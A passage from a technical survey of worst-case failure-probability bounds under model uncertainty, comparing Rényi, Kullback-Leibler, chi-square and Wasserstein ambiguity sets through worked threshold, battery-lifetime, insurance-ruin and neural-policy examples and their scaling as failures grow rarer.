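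Exchanging the roles of P and Q gives a lower bound on the failure probability. In the threshold example, this bound is 0.59 in a million when the divergence of P from Q is at most 0.005a at every order a. Shifting the mean by 0.1 away from the threshold would make the true probability 0.61 in a million, so the lower bound is about as tight as the upper one.

In another example, the disturbance evolves over time. A standard Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, runs for one unit of time, and a failure occurs if the path ever rises above 4. The nominal failure probability is 6.33 in 100,000. The true process may also have a drift, a systematic push whose strength can depend on the current position but never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The failure probability of such a process generally has no explicit formula, but D_a is at most 0.005a at every order a, just as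 for the shifted normal variable. The closed-form bound on the failure probability is then 9.8 in 100,000.

A constant upward drift of 0.1 is the worst of these processes, and for constant drift an exact formula exists. It gives 9.4 in 100,000. So a bound that uses only p and a limit on the drift is within about 4 percent of the true worst case. (The paper's own version of the bound has a misplaced minus sign that would make the nominal probability larger than 1, though the value it states for the example is correct.)

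*Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) uses the same inequality for a different purpose, to transfer results from an easy queueing model to harder ones without analysing each separately. Queues are easy to analyse when service times are exponential, and researchers often assume that they are without good evidence. The paper mentions a detailed study of call centres in which service times fit a lognormal distribution well. This case also shows a limit of the method. The lognormal tail is so much heavier than the exponential one that, for a single service time, D_a is infinite at every order above 1, even though the Kullback-Leibler divergence is finite.

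### Choosing a tail for the likelihood ratio

To limit all orders one needs a whole curve of limits, one for each a. Few engineers have an opinion about the fifth or the fiftieth moment of a likelihood ratio. Birrell and colleagues replace the curve with a more intuitive choice. They show that the Rényi divergences depend on the two models only through the function

G(r) = P( w ≥ r )

which is the nominal probability of disturbances that are at least r times as probable under Q as under P. The user chooses a distribution for a non-negative random variable Y with mean 1, because a likelihood ratio always averages to 1 under P. The ambiguity set then contains every model Q that satisfies

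E[wᵃ] ≤ E[Yᵃ] for every a > 1

One family of choices has a power-law tail:

P(Y ≥ r) = (r/r₀)^(−1/(1 − r₀)) for r > r₀

The single parameter r₀ lies between 0 and 1, and the set shrinks as r₀ approaches 1. For example, if the nominal disturbance is exponential with rate λ, the set includes the exponential distribution with the lower rate r₀λ. Birrell and colleagues also offer tails that fall exponentially, faster than exponentially or slower than exponentially, and a "Gaussian" family based on the ratio between a wide normal distribution and a narrower one. They reject the standard inequalities that need a cap on the likelihood ratio, because a cap rules out any true model with a heavier tail than the nominal one.

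Membership is fairly easy to check. A model belongs to the set if its G(r) starts above the chosen tail, crosses it once and then stays below it. However, if the nominal model is symmetric, reflecting a change from its left tail to its right tail leaves every Rényi divergence the same. The set therefore contains both the changed model and its reflection, or neither, even if only one tail causes failures.

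Their main application uses the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, counted in charging cycles until failure. They fit a gamma distribution with shape 5.38 and scale 149, so the fitted density falls like a power of the lifetime T as T approaches zero. They study the mean failure rate, which is the average of 1/T. Although this is not a probability, it depends strongly on very short lifetimes, of which the data contain few. The fitted model gives a rate of 0.00153 per cycle. A Kullback-Leibler ball gives no finite upper bound, because the nominal average of exp(c/T) is infinite for every positive c.

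The value of r₀ comes from an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the fitted gamma curve. New samples of 124 values were drawn from the data, and each was smoothed into a density and compared with the gamma curve. The divergences averaged about 0.074, which corresponds to r₀ of about 0.70. The mean failure rate is then at most 0.00194 over the power-law set, 27 percent above the fitted value, and at most 0.00198 over the Gaussian set, 29 percent above it.

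The close agreement between the two sets is weaker support than it seems, because the Gaussian family has nearly a power-law tail. Birrell and colleagues also concede that no existing theory of divergence estimation appears to cover their case rigorously. The estimate of 0.074 mostly reflects the bulk of the lifetimes, where the data are, and the shape of the tail is a modelling decision. They argue for a power law because, with so little data on early failures, the true density could well fall more slowly near zero than the fitted one.

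The modest increase of 27 percent also depends on the quantity being bounded. Under the fitted gamma curve, the probability that a battery fails within its first 100 cycles is 0.00029. Applying the two-outcome equation at every order of the same power-law set, with r₀ = 0.70, gives a worst case of about 0.0058, which is 20 times as high. The mean failure rate is more stable because most of it comes from long-lived batteries, which contribute nothing to the probability of an early failure. The Rényi set still gives a tighter bound on this probability than a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.074, whose worst case of 0.022 is nearly 4 times as high.

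Birrell and colleagues find that the Kullback-Leibler bound is tighter than the Hölder-type bound for common events but looser for sufficiently rare ones, and that the crossover point depends on the set. They suggest calculating both bounds, since this takes little computation, and using the smaller one.

### Assumptions about moments that data barely inform

The tight bound of 1.68 in a million relies on a limit on the divergence at order 53, which has to be justified. In the threshold example, multiplying the nominal density by wᵃ gives a normal curve centred at am, which is about 5.3 here. Half of the 53rd moment of the likelihood ratio therefore comes from disturbances above 5.3, which have a probability of about 6 in 100 million under the nominal model. The failure threshold is 4.753, so limiting this moment means making an assumption about disturbances inside the failure set. A thousand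 sensor readings would rarely contain one much above 3.

Some ordinary modeling errors make the Rényi divergence infinite at high orders. If the true mean is 0 but the standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the formula for normal distributions in Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis gives a finite divergence only for orders below about 5.8. The method still works with these lower orders. If the limit at each order equals the true model's divergence, the tightest bound is 14.7 in a million, at an order of about 5.6, compared with a true failure probability of 7.8 in a million. A Kullback-Leibler ball just large enough to contain the true model gives a bound of about 1,530 in a million.

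A rarer error is more troublesome. Suppose that a sensor follows the nominal model except for one reading in 10,000, which comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A thousand readings would contain no such glitch about nine times in ten, but the true failure probability is 6.7 in a million, four times the bound of 1.68 in a million. The theorem still holds because the sensor's Rényi divergence is infinite at every order from 1.125 upwards, which places it outside the ambiguity set. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence is less than 0.0003, so the loose Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005 contains it. Much of the gain from the Rényi limits thus comes from excluding glitches of this kind, and an engineer who cannot rule them out on physical grounds cannot justify using the tighter bound.

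Two proposals tie the limits more closely to data. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing a single order so that the worst-case tail, which is heavier than the nominal one, matches the edge of a confidence interval for the fitted tail. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, objects that a divergence built on a fixed power of the likelihood ratio still inflates extreme risks. He instead builds the divergence on a function f that grows faster than any power, which excludes models with heavier tails than the nominal one. He also extrapolates the nominal tail from a less extreme level that still has enough observations. This approach requires justifying that the extrapolated tail has the same shape as the true one, instead of justifying an assumption about the moments of the likelihood ratio.

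## Worst-case probability over a Wasserstein ball

Unlike the f-divergence and Rényi bounds, a Wasserstein bound depends on how close the safe disturbances lie to the failing ones, because moving probability farther increases the Wasserstein distance more. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the worst-case model moves probability into the failure set F from the nearest safe disturbances first, until the ball's radius allows no more.

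### From a transport budget to a wider failure set

Let X follow the nominal model P and Y follow an alternative model Q. The order-k Wasserstein ball of radius r around P contains Q if X and Y can be paired so that the average of d(X, Y)ᵏ is at most rᵏ. Let d(X, F) be the distance from X to the nearest disturbance in the failure set F, which is zero if X itself fails. If Y is in F, then d(X, Y)ᵏ is at least d(X, F)ᵏ, so the bound on the average limits how much probability can be moved into F from outside it.

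Put a price λ on each unit of cost and a value of 1 on each failure. Moving X into F is worthwhile only if λ d(X, F)ᵏ is below 1. For any pairing,

1_F(Y) ≤ λ d(X, Y)ᵏ + max(1 − λ d(X, F)ᵏ, 0)

If Y is a failure, d(X, Y) is at least d(X, F), so the right-hand side is at least 1. If Y is safe, the left-hand side is 0 and the inequality holds trivially. Averaging both sides and applying the budget gives

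Q(F) ≤ λ rᵏ + E[ max(1 − λ d(X, F)ᵏ, 0) ] for every λ > 0

The average on the right is under P alone. Now let u be the break-even distance, at which λuᵏ = 1. The bound becomes

Q(F) ≤ P( d(X, F) ≤ u ) + ( rᵏ − E[ d(X, F)ᵏ ; d(X, F) ≤ u ] ) / uᵏ

where the semicolon means that the average counts only disturbances within u of F. That average is the cost of moving all of them to their nearest failing points. Choose u so that this cost equals the budget:

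E[ d(X, F)ᵏ ; d(X, F) ≤ u ] = rᵏ

The last term then vanishes. The model that makes exactly these moves lies in the ball and attains the bound, so

q = P( d(X, F) ≤ u )

The worst-case failure probability is therefore the nominal probability of a wider failure set, which contains everything within u of F.

If the budget is enough to move every safe disturbance, q is 1. If the nominal model is a list of recorded disturbances, the required budget rises in jumps and the available budget can run out partway through one recording. The worst model then moves only part of that recording's probability. For example, with 1,000 equally likely recordings, none of them a failure and the nearest 3 units from F, moving all of the nearest recording's probability requires a radius of 0.003 at order 1. A radius of 0.001 is enough to move a third of it, so q is 0.00033.

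As with the Kullback-Leibler dual, a poor choice of u loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. In the threshold example at order 1 and radius 0.1, u = 2 gives a bound of 0.050 and u = 4 gives 0.058, while the best choice, u = 2.99, gives 0.039.

### Three orders, two agents

The order-infinity distance limits the longest move instead of an average. A model lies within r of P if some pairing moves no disturbance by more than r. The worst case then needs no equation for u, since a disturbance can reach F exactly when it lies within r of it:

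q = P( d(X, F) ≤ r )

Kuhn and colleagues prove a more general version, which replaces the loss at each disturbance with the worst loss within distance r of it. They note that adversarial training of neural networks uses the same modified loss.

In the threshold example, a safe disturbance x is 4.753 − x away from failure. The true model shifts every disturbance by 0.1, so its Wasserstein distance from the nominal model is 0.1 at every order. The next table uses a radius of 0.1. Its last column is for the other agent, which also has a nominal failure probability of one in a million but fails only when X is within 0.00000125 of zero.

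| Order | Widening u, threshold agent | q, fails above 4.753 | q, fails near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.99 | 0.039 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.0033 | 0.27 |
| Infinity | 0.10 | 0.0000016 | 0.080 |

For the threshold agent, the order-1 bound is about as loose as the total variation bound of 0.040. The order-infinity bound equals the true failure probability, because no model in that ball gives a higher failure probability than shifting the whole distribution by 0.1.

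The second agent has a much higher worst-case failure probability at every order, because its failures lie in the middle of the nominal distribution, where a small shift can move a lot of probability onto them. This worst case is plausible. A sensor that rounds its readings to the nearest 0.2 changes none of them by more than 0.1, but it reports exactly zero 8 percent of the time. A Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius excludes this sensor, because the nominal model gives zero probability to any single value.

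### Long moves under an average limit

The worst-case probability for the threshold agent depends so strongly on the order because a limit on an average permits a few very long moves. The threshold is 4.753 from 0, the centre of the nominal distribution. At order 1, a radius of 0.1 limits the mean distance moved to 0.1, so at most 0.1/4.753 of the probability, or about 2.1 percent, can move from 0 to the threshold. At order 2, the mean squared distance can be at most 0.01, which reduces that share to about 0.044 percent. At order infinity, no probability can move that far because every move is limited to 0.1. At orders 1 and 2, the optimal plans move more probability to the threshold than these figures because they start with disturbances that are already partway there.

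Ahn and colleagues give an example that uses the order-2 Wasserstein distance, with two standard normal disturbances and a wedge-shaped failure set whose tip is 5 units from the origin. The nominal failure probability is about 8.5 in a billion. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 widens the failure set by 0.52, more than 500 times the radius, and raises the worst-case probability to 3.1 in a million.

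Order infinity avoids this, but it excludes some ordinary errors. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the natural pairing moves x to 1.1x, a distance that grows without limit as x does. No other pairing keeps the distance bounded, so the true model lies outside every order-infinity ball. Its failure probability is 7.8 in a million, well above the bound of 1.6 in a million. The order-2 ball of radius 0.1 does contain the true model. One remedy is to use bounded disturbances. If the nominal noise stops at 6 standard deviations on either side and the true noise is 1.1 times as large, no disturbance moves by more than 0.6, and an order-infinity ball of that radius gives q = 16 in a million.

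The Rényi bound failed for the sensor with a wide glitch in one reading out of 10,000. That sensor's error distribution is also outside every order-infinity ball, but its order-2 distance from the nominal model is at most 0.02. An order-2 ball of that radius gives q = 0.00032, about 50 times the true failure probability of 6.7 in a million.

The Lévy-Prokhorov distance offers a compromise between the two kinds of limit. According to Kuhn and colleagues, its ball of radius r is equivalent to letting a fraction r of the probability move anywhere while the rest moves by at most r. For a failure probability, their general formula reduces to

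q = P( d(X, F) ≤ r ) + r

or 1 if the sum is larger. Using one number for a distance and a fraction is awkward, but the same reasoning works with two. Allowing anything at all in one reading out of 10,000, and an error of up to 0.1 in the rest, gives q = 0.000102 in the threshold example. This set contains both the shifted sensor and the one with glitches, and an engineer can discuss each number separately.

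### What the metric decides

A Wasserstein radius is meaningless without its units, since switching from metres to centimetres makes every distance 100 times as large. Units matter even more when a disturbance has several channels, because the metric then depends on how many metres of position error are treated as equivalent to one metre per second of wind.

The perception errors in the trucking study show how much this matters even when all channels have the same unit. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead in the same lane, the nominal standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres across it. Suppose one agent fails when a single error along the road exceeds 9.5 metres, and another fails when a single error across it exceeds 0.95 metres. Both thresholds are at 4.753 standard deviations, so p is one in a million for each agent. With an order-infinity radius of 0.1 metres, the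 worst case is 1.3 in a million for the first agent and 10.5 in a million for the second, because 0.1 metres is a twentieth of a standard deviation along the road but half of one across it.

Dividing each error by its standard deviation would make the two bounds equal, but the weights should reflect how well the engineer knows each channel, which can differ from how much the channel varies. A noisy sensor that has been calibrated for years should have a high weight per unit moved, and a quiet sensor that nobody has tested should have a low one. An infinite weight fixes a channel at its nominal distribution. The bound also depends on how the metric combines channels. If the metric takes the largest of the separate moves, every channel can move by r at once, whereas under the Euclidean distance the channels share that allowance.

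The metric can also make moves at large values more expensive. Birghila and colleagues study a heavy-tailed nominal model at order 1 with the distance |xˢ − yˢ|, for some power s of at least 1. The worst-case probability of exceeding a high level x is then approximately

q ≈ r x⁻ˢ

provided that the nominal tail falls faster than x⁻ˢ. The nominal tail does not appear in this formula. For example, if the nominal probability of exceeding x is x⁻⁴, then at x = 100 it is one in 100 million. With r = 0.1 the worst case is about 0.001 for s = 1 and about 0.00001 for s = 2. So at high levels the analyst's choice of s determines the bound, and the care spent on fitting the nominal tail has almost no effect. They explain that a Wasserstein ball of any radius, however small, contains models whose tails fall at very different rates.

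At the other extreme, the metric can set the distance between any two different disturbances to 1, no matter how similar they are. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance, and the duality argument again gives q = p + r.

### Disturbances outside the nominal support

The recordings above had p = 0 but q = 0.00033, because a Wasserstein ball can contain models with disturbances that cannot occur under P. The metric determines how far these disturbances are from those that can occur under P, so it must be defined for them too.

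The simulator discussed earlier adds noise to vehicle positions but never drops a detection. To include missed detections, the engineer has to add a channel that switches detection off and assign a distance to the switch. If the distance is 10, an order-1 radius of 0.1 allows missed detections in up to 1 percent of single-step rollouts. A distance of 100 reduces this to 0.1 percent. At order infinity, the ball allows none unless the radius is at least as large as the distance. With a Wasserstein ball, the engineer does not need a nominal probability of a missed detection, but still has to think of the event and choose an arbitrary distance for it. The engineer can also exclude physically impossible disturbances, such as a negative friction coefficient, by allowing moves only to possible ones and measuring the distance to the possible part of F.

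The support matters most when the nominal model is a deliberate simplification. Blanchet and Murthy consider an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums and pays claims at random times. Failure means ruin within a fixed period. The exact ruin probability is hard to calculate, so the nominal model replaces the claims with Brownian motion, for which a formula exists. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true process and this model is infinite, because real claims arrive in jumps and Brownian paths are continuous. The Wasserstein distance is finite, and they estimate an order-2 radius from samples of claims so that the ball contains the true process with high probability.

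Widening the failure set has the same effect as reducing the insurer's initial capital. With an initial capital of 250, the worst-case ruin probability equals the Brownian ruin probability for a capital of about 74. The claims in this test have a heavy tail, and the benchmark is an approximation that becomes exact as capital grows.

| Starting capital | Brownian estimate ÷ benchmark | Worst case ÷ benchmark |
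|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 12.3 |
| 150 | 0.00025 | 10.7 |
| 250 | 0.0000000000012 | 11.0 |

At the highest capital, the nominal estimate is too low by a factor of nearly a trillion, while the worst case is too high by a factor of 11. To keep the ruin probability below 1 percent, the insurer needs capital of about 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the worst case. The example favours the method because the heavy tail of the claims resembles the tail that an order-2 ball allows. With light-tailed claims, the worst case over the same kind of ball would overestimate the ruin probability by much more.

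### The distance to failure for a neural policy

The formula for q requires the distance from each sampled disturbance to the nearest failure. This distance has a simple expression when the failure is crossing a threshold or an insurer's ruin. For a drone flown by a neural network, a rollout shows only whether one disturbance sequence causes failure. Finding the nearest failing sequence requires searching over the disturbances at every time step, through a simulator and a network whose response has many local minima.

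Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, faced the same problem with image classifiers. They could not feasibly compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image, so they ran a gradient-based attack and recorded the nearest error it found. Such a search can only overestimate the distance. This is dangerous when calculating a worst-case probability, because if the distances are too large, too few rollouts count as being near F and the calculated q is too low. A search can therefore show that an agent is fragile, but it cannot establish an upper bound on the failure probability.

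The shape of F matters as well, and here a theorem gives a limit. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as stated in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), applies to standard normal disturbances in any number of dimensions, with Euclidean distance:

P( d(X, F) ≤ u ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + u )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The two sides are equal when F is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. The failure set of the threshold agent is a half-space, so its column in the earlier table shows the lowest q that any failure set with a nominal probability of one in a million can have. If the failure set instead consists of many small, separate regions with the same total probability, more of the safe disturbances lie close to one of them and q is higher.

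Whether learned systems have such scattered failures is an empirical question. For the five image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested, the typical distance from a noisy image to the nearest error found was close to the half-space value, but individual images could deviate a lot. For one picture of a panda, the half-space model predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean image, based on how often noise changed the label to "miniature poodle". An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error in a different region, about ten times closer, at 0.024. These classifiers make a single decision, so the results are only weak evidence about policies that act over hundreds of steps.

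### An upper bound from the safety margin

A simulator usually reports more than success or failure. It can also report a safety margin, such as the smallest gap between the truck and any other vehicle during the rollout, which is positive when the rollout is safe. Suppose that changing the disturbances by a distance s never changes the margin by more than Ls. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. A rollout within r of a failure then has a margin of at most Lr, and at order infinity

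q ≤ P( margin ≤ L r )

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this inequality in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* and use it in a safety filter, which decides during operation when a vehicle should switch to a cautious backup controller. To apply the inequality, one runs ordinary rollouts under the nominal model and counts those whose margin is at most L times the radius, without having to locate F. The count has sampling error, which needs its own confidence limit.

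The argument extends to the other orders. Let M be the margin, or zero for a failed rollout. The distance to F is at least M/L, and putting a smaller distance into the dual formula can only raise the bound. One therefore finds the level v at which

E[ Mᵏ ; M ≤ v ] = (L r)ᵏ

and obtains q ≤ P(M ≤ v). In the threshold example the margin is 4.753 − X and L is 1, so the bounds equal the exact values at all three orders.

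This use of L differs from the more common one in learning theory. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, so the worst expected loss over an order-1 ball is at most the nominal expected loss plus Lr. That formula does not apply directly to a failure probability, because the failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of F and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The margin argument in effect replaces the jump with a ramp. At order 1, the ramp falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to v, so its Lipschitz constant is L/v, where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the margin.

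The bound is valid only if L is large enough. If the simulator's equations are known, it may be possible to derive L from them. Otherwise, it has to be estimated. In a racing simulation, Cherenson and colleagues used 100 recorded laps to set L = 2 for all states. With a radius of 0.25, the filter counted a simulated rollout as unsafe if it came within 0.5 metres of the edge of a track 6 metres wide. Estimating L from a sample has the same weakness as an attack search, because the sample may not include the steepest change. If L is too small, the supposed upper bound may be too low. Cherenson and colleagues note that statistical methods can attach a confidence level to the estimate.

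### When the Lipschitz constant is too large

The bound becomes useless once Lr approaches the margins of ordinary rollouts. In the threshold example the true L is 1, but suppose the engineer can prove only a larger value. At order infinity and radius 0.1, the bound is 1.6 in a million for L = 1, 87 in a million for L = 10, 0.3 percent for L = 20, and 60 percent for L = 50. Agents that normally operate with small margins have this problem even when L is modest. If a truck routinely passes other vehicles with a gap of 1 metre, a bound with an Lr of 1 metre counts every such pass as a potential collision.

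L is often large when episodes are long. If a feedback controller shrinks the effect of earlier disturbances by 10 percent at each step, their combined effect never exceeds 10 times the initial effect of the largest one, so L can stay moderate however long the episode lasts. If the effect instead grows by 10 percent at each step, a disturbance at the start of a 100-step episode can have nearly 14,000 times its initial effect by the end.

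Chaotic systems show this growth for arbitrarily small differences. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the gap between two nearby trajectories grows like exp(λt), where λ now denotes the Lyapunov exponent. Predictions of the state stop being useful after about 1/λ. At time 10/λ, the formula gives a growth factor of about 22,000. If the margin depends directly on the state at that time and both are in metres, keeping Lr below 1 metre requires a radius of less than 0.05 millimetres.

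Trained policies can produce such dynamics in standard test environments. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested policies from three widely used training methods on simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. All three methods gave positive Lyapunov exponents in these two tasks, and trajectories that started 0.0001 units apart diverged significantly. Low average sensitivity in other situations does not make L small, because L must cover the steepest change anywhere near the failure set.

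For some agents no finite L exists. A planner that brakes when an estimated gap falls below a limit can turn an arbitrarily small change in sensor noise into a large change in the margin. Over an unlimited horizon, even smooth components do not guarantee a finite L. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) constructs a system on the interval from 0 to 1 whose rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz, but whose long-run value is not a Lipschitz function of the starting state, because one step of the dynamics can double a difference between states and the doublings accumulate.

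The same paper proves that the worst-case value over Wasserstein balls at each step is locally Lipschitz for every positive radius, under suitable conditions on the dynamics. This result applies to the solution of the robust problem, which one would first have to compute. It does not give a constant L for the margin of an already trained agent.

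## How loose the bounds become as failures get rarer

Most of the bounds fall far more slowly than the nominal failure probability p when the ball's radius is fixed. In the running example, raising the failure threshold from 4.753 to 5.998 lowers p from one in a million to one in a billion. The true model still has mean 0.1, and each ball keeps the same radius, just large enough to contain that model.

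| Ambiguity set | q when p = 10⁻⁶ | q when p = 10⁻⁹ | Factor by which q falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model, for comparison | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 890 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 890 |
| Rényi, all orders | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 890 |
| Rényi, order 10 only | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 |
| Chi-square | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 |
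| Wasserstein, order 2 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 1.4 |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.0 |

Cutting the agent's failure probability under the nominal model by a factor of a thousand lowers the worst-case bound by a factor of about two for the Kullback-Leibler ball and barely changes it for the total variation ball.

A designer may need to know how high the threshold must be for the bound to drop to one in a million. The required threshold is 4.85 under the true model and 4.86 for the Rényi set with all orders. It rises to 6.4 for the chi-square ball, about 100 for the Kullback-Leibler ball, about 105 for the order-2 Wasserstein ball and about 100,000 for the order-1 ball. No threshold is high enough for total variation. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025)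 prove results of this kind for a general design problem, which covers cases such as choosing a power company's capacity so that demand rarely exceeds it. As the permitted failure probability goes to zero, Kullback-Leibler, Wasserstein and moment-based sets lead to exponentially higher costs than the nominal model does, while suitably chosen f-divergences raise costs by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. In the example, if α is the permitted probability, the nominal threshold grows like √(2 log(1/α)), but the thresholds for the Kullback-Leibler and order-2 Wasserstein balls grow like 0.1/√α.

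### Rates at a fixed radius

The rates for f-divergences follow from the two-outcome equation

p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

If q goes to zero along with p, the argument of f in the second term approaches 1, where f is zero. The first term must then supply almost the whole radius, which gives

q ≈ p f⁻¹(r/p)

where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f on ratios above 1. Birghila and colleagues prove this for functions f that are smooth and strictly convex, have zero slope at 1, grow roughly like a power of s, and satisfy f(s)/s → ∞. The slope condition costs nothing, because adding a multiple of s − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged. The faster f grows, the smaller its inverse and the tighter the bound.

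| Ambiguity set | q for very small p | Change in p that halves q |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | r | none |
| Kullback-Leibler | r / log(1/p) | squaring p |
| Chi-square | √(r p) | dividing p by 4 |
| Rényi, one order a | (exp((a − 1)r) − 1)^(1/a) · p^(1 − 1/a) | dividing p by 2^(a/(a−1)) |
| Rényi, D_a ≤ a m²/2 at all orders | p · exp(m√(2 log(1/p)) − m²/2) | dividing p by slightly more than 2 |

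The Kullback-Leibler formula becomes accurate only slowly as p falls. When p is one in a billion, it gives 0.00024, while the exact value is 0.00042. With a limit on the Rényi divergence at a single order a, the inflation factor grows like p^(−1/a), so at order 10 it doubles each time p falls by a factor of a thousand. With limits at all orders, it grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. These rates assume a fixed radius. Shrinking the radius as data accumulate lowers every bound, but keeping the Kullback-Leibler inflation factor at 2 would require a radius of only 0.39p.

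If f(s)/s instead approaches a finite constant, the bound has a floor, as it does for total variation. Birghila and colleagues show that q then tends to a positive number that depends only on f and the radius. This happens because moving a unit of probability into the failure set adds only a bounded amount to the divergence, however rare failures are under the nominal model. For example, the triangular discrimination, with f(s) = (s − 1)²/(s + 1), has the floor 2r/(2 + r). (Their general equation for the floor has a minus sign that should be a plus, but the floors they list for particular divergences are correct.)

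The Wasserstein rate depends on the shape of the failure set and on the nominal tail. Ahn and colleagues take a standard normal nominal model in any number of dimensions and a closed convex failure set that has an interior and does not contain the origin. They push the set outwards so that its nearest point is at distance c from the origin, and let c grow. For an order-2 ball of radius r, they prove that the bound q eventually satisfies c²q ≥ r², up to an arbitrarily small error. The bound therefore falls no faster than 1/c², while the nominal probability falls roughly like exp(−c²/2). The bound also falls no more slowly than 1/c², because every model in the ball has a bounded second moment, and Markov's inequality then limits the probability of any event at distance c or more to a constant multiple of 1/c².

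Their proof also shows that the widened failure set moves away from the origin as c grows, but more and more slowly relative to c. In the running example, raising the threshold from 4.753 to 5.998 moves the edge of the widened set only from 2.72 to 3.00. At the higher threshold, the limiting value r²/c² is 0.00028, about a fifth of the exact bound.

The order-2 Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler bounds decline at similar speeds because, around a standard normal model, the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance is at most twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence (Talagrand's inequality). The Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005 therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, and its bound is the smaller of the two for every failure set.

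### The tails inside a ball

The worst model changes with the threshold, but slow rates do not require a model tailored to one failure set. In their work on extreme values, Blanchet and Murthy show that a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius contains a single model whose tail beyond x is at least a constant times 1/log²(p(x)), where p(x) is the nominal tail probability. If the nominal model is normal, this tail falls like 1/x⁴. If it is exponential, the tail falls like 1/x² and the variance is infinite. If it is a power law, the tail falls like 1/log² x and the mean is infinite. A smaller radius reduces the constant but does not change the rate.

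Rényi balls of order above 1 give less extreme worst-case tails. Extreme-value theory describes a tail by a shape parameter, which is positive for power laws (a tail like x⁻³ has shape 1/3), zero for light tails such as the normal, and negative for distributions with an upper limit. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case tail over a ball of order a has the nominal shape multiplied by a/(a − 1), whatever the ball's radius. The theorem requires a distribution function that is smooth near its upper end and meets a standard regularity condition there. A nominal tail of x⁻³ becomes x⁻¹·⁵ at order 2 and x⁻²·⁴ at order 5. A normal tail keeps shape zero, so the worst case still falls faster than any power of x.

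At order 1, the Kullback-Leibler case, the multiplier is infinite. The worst-case tail around a Gumbel model, whose own tail falls exponentially, then decays as a power law like 1/x. Around a power-law model, the worst-case tail decays logarithmically.

Birghila and colleagues calculate the same kind of change for a family of power-law models. A chi-square ball halves the tail exponent, and a Kullback-Leibler ball again leaves only logarithmic decay. Their Wasserstein bound instead takes its exponent s from the metric. In their fire insurance example, the fitted exponent of 2.03 falls to 1.32 in the f-divergence ball, while the Wasserstein ball uses s = 1.5 and a radius of 3.2. The Wasserstein curve is higher over the range they plot, but its larger exponent means it must eventually drop below the f-divergence curve. The asymptotic formulas cross at a claim of about 250 million kroner. Comparing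 decay rates can therefore rank the bounds wrongly at the probabilities an engineer cares about.

Heavy tails inside the ball loosen the bound most when it applies to an average of extreme losses. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) tabulates when the worst-case conditional value-at-risk is finite. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, it is finite for a normal nominal model but infinite for lognormal, Pareto and Student t models. With a total variation ball, it is infinite for any nominal model whose losses have no upper limit. Blanchet and Murthy call analyses with such infinite results "neither useful nor interesting". That criticism does not directly apply to a failure probability, which cannot exceed 1 and does not depend on how far the agent exceeds its limit. Heavy tails still make the bound fall more slowly as failures get rarer.

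### Light tails, heavy tails and missing data

Deo proves that, contrary to intuition, robust bounds based on Wasserstein balls are loosest for light-tailed disturbances. He studies the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes and similar measures of tail risk. An order-k ball of radius r raises this average by r/β^(1/k), whatever the nominal model, because the worst model in the ball shifts the whole upper tail by that amount.

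With β at one in a million, order 2 and radius 0.1, the shift is 100. Under the standard normal model, the average of the worst millionth is 4.9 and the worst case is about 105. Under a power law with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, the average is 150 and the worst case is 250. The same shift is much larger relative to the light tail's average than to the heavy tail's. By Deo's theorem, as β goes to zero, the logarithm of the worst case divided by the logarithm of the nominal value tends to γ/k for a power law with exponent γ above k, and to infinity for light tails.

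Failure probabilities behave the same way. If the agent fails when the power-law disturbance exceeds 100, p is one in a million. The order-2 ball of radius 0.1 widens the failure set by 50 and gives q = 8 in a million. If the threshold is 1,000, p is one in a billion and q is 31 in a billion. The inflation factors are 8 and 31, compared with about 3,300 and 1.3 million for the normal disturbance, although the two disturbances have similar standard deviations.

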